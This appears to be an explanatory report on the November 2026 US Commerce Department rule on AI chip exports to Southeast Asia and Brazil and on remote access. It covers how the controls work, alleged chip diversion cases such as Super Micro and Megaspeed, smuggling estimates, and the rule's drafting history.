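# US Export Rules on AI Chips for Southeast Asia: The Commerce Department's November 2026 Draft and the Rule That Followed

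## What did the Commerce Department draft, and how do export controls on AI chips work?

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting shipments of American AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule also restricts supplies to data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It is an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it, and it remains in force. Days before the rule was issued, The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that officials were finishing a draft. On November 16, the Wall Street Journal mistakenly called the issued text a "new proposed rule", in a passage that Political Wire reprinted in *Commerce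 Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the rule under the title *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But BIS may not have drafted it. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

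A US agency normally proposes a rule, collects public comments and then issues a final version. People must obey an interim final rule from its effective date, and the agency collects comments afterward. The comment period here runs to January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites a description of the procedure as one that agencies often keep for emergencies. For the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), it is closer to routine. When companies complained about its use for the first AI chip controls of October 2022, BIS (2023) answered that it had long published most of its rules this way or as direct final rules. It chose this route for speed, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time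 to stockpile parts for supercomputers.

CBS News, in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), called the new rule "temporary", which is also misleading. "Interim" means that BIS expects to revise the rule, and the revision can be stricter. The October 2022 controls were also an interim final rule. BIS received 43 relevant comments on their chip provisions, then widened and rewrote those provisions a year later in a second interim final rule.

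### Licenses, and how US law follows a chip

BIS regulates exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian and "dual-use" goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The same AI chip, for example, can run a shopping site or help design a weapon.

Most American goods can be exported without a license from BIS. A license permits a particular transaction, specifying the item, quantity, buyer and purpose. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A requirement that depends on the country is called a destination control, and one that depends on the use is called an end-use control. The November 2026 rule contains both. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let an exporter proceed without applying for a license if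 the transaction meets the listed conditions.

An exporter that needs a license may still be allowed to ship, depending on how BIS reviews the application. BIS publishes its review policy for each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect a license unless something is wrong, and under a presumption of denial, it can expect a refusal. Under case-by-case review, the outcome depends on the facts and is much harder to predict from outside. Buyers in a country that becomes subject to a license requirement therefore also need to know which policy applies.

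US law also continues to apply to an item after its first sale. If an American company ships a server full of AI chips to a distributor in Singapore, that is an export. If the distributor sends the server on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if the Malaysian buyer then hands it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Each step can require its own license. The EAR bind the Malaysian companies with respect to that server even if they have no American staff and no contract with the chip's maker.

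US export controls also cover many chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, has most of its chips made in Taiwan, and a server can go from an Asian factory to an Asian data center without passing through the US. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is produced with certain American technology, software or factory equipment, as practically every advanced chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 extended this reach to listed AI chips and computers destined for "any location worldwide". The November 2026 rule repeals most of that earlier rule but, as Morrison Foerster points out, keeps the worldwide reach. Without that reach, license requirements for Malaysia or Thailand would miss much of the trade.

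### Which chips the rule covers

Every controlled item has a classification number on a list that BIS maintains. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the type of item (A for physical equipment). Number 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. Number 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, which matters because data centers mostly buy whole servers.

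Some servers have another feature, such as encryption, that puts them under a different number, so they would avoid the controls on 3A090 and 4A090 items. In 2023, BIS brought them under the controls by adding paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries, for products that belong there but also have the performance of a 3A090 or 4A090 item. Together with the 3A090 and 4A090 items, these products make up the covered chips. BIS calls them "advanced SI" items in the rule. SI stands for Super Intelligence, the term that a 2026 executive order substituted for artificial intelligence in federal documents, and the new name does not affect which chips need a license.

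What puts a chip under 3A090 is mainly a score called total processing performance (TPP). The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. Short numbers are coarse but quick to compute with, and AI models tolerate them well. Take Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022. It performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it manages about half as many operations, some 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 again comes to roughly 15,800. That is why the formula includes the bit length: a maker cannot lower the score by quoting the speed at a different precision. (The speed has to be the one for ordinary, "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which the H100 reaches only when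 it can skip over zeros in the data.)

Since 2023, a TPP of 4,800 has been enough on its own to bring a chip under 3A090, and less powerful chips can qualify if their performance is high relative to their area. The H100, which is several years old by late 2026, has a TPP more than three times that threshold.

Regulators also add up chips' TPP scores to measure the capacity of a data center or a country's total purchases. The AI Diffusion Rule would have given many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. That is 15,800 TPP per chip, the H100's score. The new remote-access control has a limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s.

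TPP measures peak arithmetic and ignores memory, which is a weakness. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, which makes it clearly better for running large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security partly acknowledged this problem in a January 2026 rule on sales to China, which set a ceiling on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes a second) alongside a TPP ceiling of 21,000 and named the H200 as a chip that fits under both.

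### Country Group D:5 and the question of headquarters

The EAR sort countries into lettered and numbered groups. Country Group D:5 contains the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For these purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau, a Chinese territory with its own customs regime, is not in the group, so BIS names it separately, and the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau" appears throughout the chip rules. In the AI chip trade, the phrase nearly always means China, because few of the other countries on the list have companies that could fill a large data center.

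BIS bases its license requirements on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are delivered. Since its 2023 rule, a buyer of covered chips anywhere outside the United States needs a license if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the license requirement by setting up a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and having the chips sent there.

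Exporters were unsure for a while whether the headquarters test still applied, because BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had amended the same paragraph of the EAR. BIS confirmed that the test did apply in guidance that Tech Times, in *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), dates to May 31, 2026. The legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had applied all along.

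The test can make ownership matter more than location. Under the January 2026 rule, an application to ship H200s from the United States to a buyer in China could get case-by-case review if it met certain conditions. An application to ship the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country, such as Malaysia, still faced an explicit presumption of denial (Federal Register, 2026), so on paper the company had a better chance of getting them in China.

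### Diversion and remote access

There are two ways for a Chinese company to gain access to a chip it could not lawfully buy, and they call for different remedies.

Diversion involves physically moving the hardware. For example, a trading company in Malaysia might order servers, tell the seller they are for a local data center, and then pass them to a buyer in China. If the seller would have needed a license to ship to that buyer directly, someone in the chain has broken US law, but BIS has difficulty detecting such violations. A license requirement for Malaysia helps because officials can examine the Malaysian buyer and refuse the license before the servers leave.

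Remote access doesn't involve moving chips. Engineers in Beijing log in over a network to train their model on servers in Malaysia, and the data center's owner is who it claims to be. Until November 2026 this was generally lawful. According to the legal alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS reasoned that the customer receives only the results of calculations, not hardware, software or controlled technology, so nothing is exported. That was a sensible reading for the cloud computing of 2009, but a company that wants to train an AI model needs the calculations and has little reason to care where the chips are.

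BIS regulates the rental business indirectly, by attaching the license requirement to the chips. It has not declared that renting out a computer is an export. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers covered chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. If a data center takes on such customers only after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator may need a license at that point. Most of the old position is unchanged, and a small rental to a Chinese customer is still outside the control.

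Press accounts have confused diversion with remote access. The Wall Street Journal, in the passage that Political Wire reprinted, described the licenses for the five countries as a way to stop Chinese customers from using data centers there remotely. BIS says it chose those countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and it addresses remote access through a separate control that applies worldwide. The two overlap in practice, since an official considering a shipment to a Malaysian data center can presumably ask who will be renting the machines. Johnson wrongly describes the remote-access control as one on data centers located in embargoed countries. It depends on where a data center's customers have their headquarters, regardless of where the data center is.

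### The four parts of the rule

The rule runs to 132 pages, and its provisions fall into four groups:

1. The destination control requires a license for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent and the supplier meets reporting requirements.
2. The remote-access control requires a license for covered chips going to data centers, in any country, that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau, with an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.
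3. For the factories that make and package advanced chips, BIS has cut the number of ways to rebut its presumption that a chip is a covered one, depending on where the chip's designer or its ultimate parent is based.
4. BIS has formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The repealed rule was never enforced. The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licenses for covered chips worldwide, sorted countries into three tiers with quotas for the middle one, and for the first time controlled the export of certain AI models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. American companies and allied governments objected, and the Trump administration dropped enforcement that May but left the text in the regulations. For eighteen months, exporters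 had to work out which parts of the written regulations BIS still meant to enforce. The repeal ends the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. BIS replaced them with a list of five countries from outside the groups that already needed licenses. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

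## How have Chinese companies reached American AI chips through Southeast Asia?

Chinese companies have reached advanced American chips through Southeast Asia by buying chips that others smuggled out of the region and by renting chips that stayed there. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026. The largest smuggling scheme that US prosecutors have alleged involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers, as did a rental that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was planning in Malaysia in March 2026.

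The region suited both kinds of business. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, points to its land and electricity for data centers, its fast-growing digital markets, and a professed neutrality that lets it do business with both Washington and Beijing. Singapore has little land to spare, but many companies place and pay for their orders there. Sales billed to Singapore have made up nearly a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*, a summary of a New York Times analysis. Yet a Singaporean minister told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to the country came to less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Billing through a financial center is ordinary, so a supplier has no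 reason to be suspicious when a Singaporean company orders servers for a data center in neighboring Malaysia.

Buying through Southeast Asia also had a legal advantage. Before November 2026, an exporter could send the newest Nvidia chips to a Malaysian or Indonesian company without asking BIS, provided that the buyer had no parent company in China or another embargoed country and the exporter knew of no plan to pass the chips on. Because no official reviewed the sale beforehand, the exporter had to judge whether the buyer was genuine, despite having an interest in making the sale.

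### Diversion: the Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers, in the $2.5 billion diversion case. The three were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not charge or name Super Micro.

The scheme depended on a company somewhere in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call "Company-1". They set out the following steps in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*:

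1. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, told Company-1's executives what to order.
2. Super Micro built the servers, many of them in the United States, and often shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and from there to Company-1.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1 prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve the sales.

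The defendants also allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers to show inspectors. These were non-working replicas of the servers they had sent to China. Some were in place for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes.

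Officials could have anticipated this. In 2025 testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited December 2024 reporting on smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and put them on other machines before an inspection.

The $2.5 billion is the value of Company-1's purchases from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, though news reports have treated it as the amount diverted. Prosecutors have valued the servers shipped to China only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, at $510 million or more. They also allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying and that most of its servers went to China, so the total diverted was probably well over $1 billion.

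Sun, the broker, pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw, the co-founder, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them.

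### The Singapore and Thailand cases

Singapore began investigating after an anonymous tip that companies were exporting servers to Malaysia, possibly for shipment elsewhere, and that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. Police charged three men with fraud in February 2025. By mid-November 2026 the authorities had charged five people and six companies.

Most of the case concerns the Aperia group, a set of Singaporean technology companies. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), prosecutors' main accusation is that between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, and two colleagues falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. They also accuse another man, Li Ming, of falsely telling Super Micro in November 2023 that a company named Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease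 them to others. A leasing business would have an obvious reason to buy far more servers than it needs for itself.

Police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million), and prosecutors allege that Wei put more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds toward a house (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). On November 13, 2026, three days before BIS issued its rule, prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, accusing him of consenting to money laundering by two companies where he was an officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies had acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. If these were standard eight-chip servers, they held about 7,300 chips.

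These charges are unproven and concern lies to suppliers and the handling of the proceeds, so even convictions would not establish that the chips reached China. Investigators have traced the servers to Malaysia, but what happened to them after that is not publicly known.

In a smaller US case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men tried to obtain millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian company and send them to China through Thailand (Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). The charge is also unproven.

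### How many chips reached China?

Nobody knows, and the best estimates have very wide ranges. They also cover smuggling into China by any route, not just through Southeast Asia.

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, underestimated how many AI chips smugglers working for China could move in a year, putting the number at thousands to tens of thousands (CNAS, 2023). Allen's industry sources told him that large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's H100 was under way by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

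In a new estimate for 2024, the think tank found that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). CNAS used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 percent of China's capacity for training AI models and 6 percent of its capacity for running them.

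The newest detailed estimate is *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It covers all the chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's computing speed relative to an H100, and it counts one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips as about two and a half.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
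| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as cited by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

These estimates differ less than they seem to. Epoch AI's median for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. Most of Epoch AI's total comes from 2025, when smugglers moved more chips and better ones. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

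Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the supply end, the researchers added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this figure for allegations that might be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

Epoch AI also made a demand-side estimate by multiplying the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Journalists can count the dealers because selling the chips is legal within China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After allowing for chips that never pass through a dealer, it reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips. It then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply-side one.

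The rough agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but each depends on a number that is close to a guess. The supply-side method depends on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 percent. Across that range, total smuggling would be anywhere from 1.25 to 10 times the known cases.

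Two known cases account for most of the 282,000. About 141,000 come from Super Micro and another 111,000 from Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, according to press reports, imported far more chips than its data centers held. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

Smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025 if the median estimate is right, and more than half if the top of the range is right.

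Epoch AI doesn't divide its total by route, but in its list of cases, those involving a Southeast Asian company (Super Micro, Megaspeed, Aperia and Li Ming) make up about 95 percent of the alleged total. That supports BIS's claim that the region has an unusually high risk of diversion. The figure may overstate the region's share, though, because investigators who have found one scheme in Singapore will look for others there, and smaller operations through other countries attract less attention.

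### Why renting was legal

Smuggling is expensive as well as risky. Resellers charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, and the buyer can't count on the manufacturer for repairs. A Chinese company that only wanted the computing power could rent it instead of buying chips.

The legal basis was the January 2009 opinion, which dealt with a different technology. It was a reply to a question about cloud computing, which then meant letting customers store data or run set programs on other people's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) found that this was not an export and told providers that they did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

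It made an exception for weapons, barring American companies and citizens from providing computing power that they knew would directly help to develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the person asking had told BIS that providers could not see what programs their customers ran, so few providers would ever have known.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. It found no export of software when foreign customers use a program on an American server without downloading it, even when the program uses strong encryption and the customer is a foreign government. Neither opinion concerned AI chips, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Still, the reasoning plainly covered a data center in Malaysia, since it was hard to see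 how renting out a computer there could be an export if renting one out in the United States was not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not set limits specific to AI until May 13, 2025. According to its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), anyone who knew that a model trained for a Chinese-headquartered customer would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction might need a license. This applied to anyone shipping covered chips to a data center for such training, data centers that already had the chips, and Americans who supported the work.

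"Knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS warned companies against "self-blinding", or taking care not to find out. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that trained such models on the Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. Companies on the list generally need a license to receive American goods, so a listed data center could find it very hard to buy more chips.

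Data centers could still legally rent any number of chips to a Chinese company training a model for an ordinary commercial product, such as a video app or a chatbot, unless they had reason to think the model was for spies or weapons. Such knowledge is hard to prove because a general-purpose model can be as useful to an army as to a bank, and its developer may not know in advance who will use it.

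### Who rented, and how much

Because of the headquarters test, a company with no Chinese parent had to own the chips in these deals.

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup developing AI for finance and health care, gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the chips went from Nvidia to Aivres, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, and then to the Indonesian company that operated them. The US government did not allow sales of Blackwell chips to China, but lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Although INF Tech is small by the standards of Chinese AI, it could use at least three times as much computing power as the new remote-access control allows without a license.

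On March 12, 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200 chips. That is about 90,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times the combined total Epoch AI attributes to Aperia and Li Ming. ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China and to serve its customers worldwide.

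Aolani would formally own and operate the machines, and Nvidia said the arrangement was legal if the cluster complied with US export controls, Tom's Hardware reports. But Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and the new systems, all for a single customer, would cost more than $2.5 billion, so it would be an independent owner mostly in name. These were plans, and the reports do not show how many of the chips Aolani had installed by November. ByteDance was also in talks about more chips in Indonesia, according to The Decoder.

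These deals were part of a wider expansion. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Chinese internet companies have been building data centers in Southeast Asia for the past two years, and Fortune (2026) names ByteDance and Alibaba's cloud business among the companies adding capacity fastest in Jakarta. Some of this construction is unrelated to American export controls, because both companies have customers in the region and an app with millions of Indonesian users needs computers nearby.

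The best regional count is the New York Times analysis that Faisal summarizes. It links at least 29 of the 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to companies with Chinese part-owners or Chinese customers. One of these data centers opened in Malaysia for ByteDance in 2022, the year the United States first restricted AI chips to China. The count can't be converted into a number of chips, because a site with one small Chinese tenant counts as much as one that ByteDance fills.

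Estimates exist for smuggled chips, but nobody has published one for rented chips. Epoch AI left rentals out of its total because they were generally legal, which also means there are no indictments from which to count them. The companies' reaction to the rule is some evidence that they relied on renting. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

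## Why did the rule come out in November 2026?

When BIS issued the November 2026 rule, the Trump administration had been trying to replace the AI Diffusion Rule for about eighteen months, and journalists had known of a draft on remote access since August. On October 29, the New York Times published allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned two weeks later, and the rule came out four days after that. The scandal probably brought the release forward, but it explains much less of the rule's content, because most of the main ideas had already appeared in earlier drafts and official statements.

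### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration designed the AI Diffusion Rule to stop buyers from avoiding country-based restrictions by moving to a country that wasn't listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had restricted AI chips for China in October 2022, and in 2023 it extended the license requirement to more than 40 other countries, partly to prevent smuggling. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It also argued that any export carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and based in an allied country with strong export controls.

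That was the reasoning behind the worldwide license requirement. Officials would have reviewed each application based on the destination's sensitivity, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had agreed to. Developers need very large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models, and BIS wanted companies to build those clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion. All five countries in the November 2026 rule were in the tier with quotas.

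Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it was dropping the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation", according to Briefly's *Washington reportedly moves to put AI chips on tighter leash*. The original problem remained because Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the 2023 list.

### Drafts in 2025 and early 2026

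Commerce promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" to replace the AI Diffusion Rule, but its first known draft was narrow. In July 2025, officials planned to repeal that rule while requiring licenses for AI chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Trade data showed that chip shipments to Malaysia had surged. Malaysian officials had promised to examine the imports closely, but the draft suggested that Washington was still worried.

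The draft made some concessions to business. Companies headquartered in the United States or a few dozen friendly countries could have kept shipping chips to Malaysia and Thailand for a few months without a license. Other exemptions would have protected chipmakers that use Southeast Asian factories for packaging, the step in which a finished chip gets its casing. But the draft left open what security conditions data centers abroad should meet, and nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that its rules would have stopped a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia.

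A month earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told lawmakers that American allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data center and the cloud service that used it. Jensen Huang had said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, though Free Malaysia Today notes that he was not speaking about any particular country. Commerce did not issue the draft.

The next known draft, which Commerce officials wrote in March 2026, was much broader. It would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). This would have given the United States broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centers, and on what terms. The draft was close to the rule that the administration had abandoned ten months earlier,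 and the White House objected almost immediately. A White House official told reporters that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls or his wish to encourage exports of American AI technology, according to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026).

Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, about a week after the first reports. The notice appeared on the website of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agencies' rules before publication, and gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* attributes the withdrawal to resistance from the American AI industry. That may be right, but the White House's objection alone would have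 been enough to stop the draft.

Commerce had few options after March. Trump opposed anything resembling Biden's worldwide licensing, while a rule for two countries would not have covered their neighbors or restricted rentals. The November 2026 rule avoids both problems because its list of countries is short and its worldwide control on remote access doesn't affect most buyers.

### From the August draft to the rule

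The Information first reported the remote-access control in late August 2026, in *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*. Tom's Hardware summarized that report on August 28, describing a rule aimed at Chinese companies' use of servers in countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Commerce was considering showing the rule to trade groups for comment as early as September.

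Chinese companies evidently took the draft seriously. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in the first half of November that Chinese AI firms were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad while the rule was still unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025, Opens Probe* (2026).

On November 12, The Information reported that Commerce was finalizing the rule. BIS dated its press release Sunday, November 15, but news outlets reported it on Monday, November 16. The Wall Street Journal's story that Monday confusingly refers to a "proposed" rule, though its opening sentence correctly describes the rule as issued. At that point, companies had three days before the rule took effect.

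| Version | What it would have controlled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Shipments worldwide, with quotas for many countries | BIS never enforced it and repealed it in November 2026 |
| Draft reported in July 2025 | Shipments to Malaysia and Thailand | Commerce did not issue it |
| Draft reported in March 2026 | Virtually all shipments worldwide | Commerce withdrew it on March 13 |
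| Draft reported in August 2026 | Chinese companies' remote access through countries such as Thailand and Singapore | It apparently developed into the November 2026 rule |
| November 2026 rule | Shipments to five countries, and to data centers anywhere that have large customers from China or another embargoed country | In force since November 19 |

The issued rule appears to combine the July 2025 and August 2026 drafts. The licenses for Malaysia and Thailand and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule come from the July 2025 draft, and the August 2026 draft added the remote-access control. The exemption for American recipients resembles what Lutnick described to lawmakers in June 2025.

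However, the rule adds Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to the two countries in the 2025 draft. Press accounts of the drafts did not mention Brazil. The 2025 draft would have given temporary relief to companies from the United States and a few dozen friendly countries, whereas the lasting exemption in the November 2026 rule is for American recipients only. A Japanese or German cloud company with a data center in Malaysia therefore has more reason to object to the final rule than to the 2025 draft. The remote-access control applies in every country, though early reports named only Thailand and Singapore. Either officials widened it after August or the reports gave those two countries as examples.

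### Megaspeed and its chips

Megaspeed had been under investigation for almost two years when it became widely known. *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in late 2024 and later handed it to the Justice Department. Investigators watching Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen and senior Megaspeed executive, found that she was close to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The Times also reported that American intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears.

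In three years, Megaspeed went from a dormant subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). The investigation quotes a view that it was hard not to see a "Chinese state-sponsored network" for getting around export controls.

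Press reports give very different figures for its purchases, partly because they measure different things:

- The New York Times reported that a Megaspeed affiliate had bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026).
- Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang helped to broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.
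- A headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China that the ties between the two Huangs made possible.
- Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the point in 2025 when Nvidia says it cut the company off, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

Deals can include orders that were never delivered, so the $12 billion may overstate what Megaspeed received. The $4.8 billion is a minimum for a single affiliate.

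ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia works out at roughly $70,000 per chip, including the rest of the system. At that price, $4.8 billion would buy about 70,000 chips and $12 billion about 170,000. The imports after the cutoff would come to about 11,000 chips. Older chips cost less, so Megaspeed may have had more chips than this, but less powerful ones.

Legally, what Megaspeed did with the chips matters more than how many it bought. Sending them to China without a license would have been a crime, while renting them out from Southeast Asia was generally legal. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still in China, its purchases needed licenses under the headquarters test, wherever the chips went. CNN's account of the company's origins makes that possibility worth taking seriously, though a Chinese past does not prove that Megaspeed was Chinese-owned when it bought the chips.

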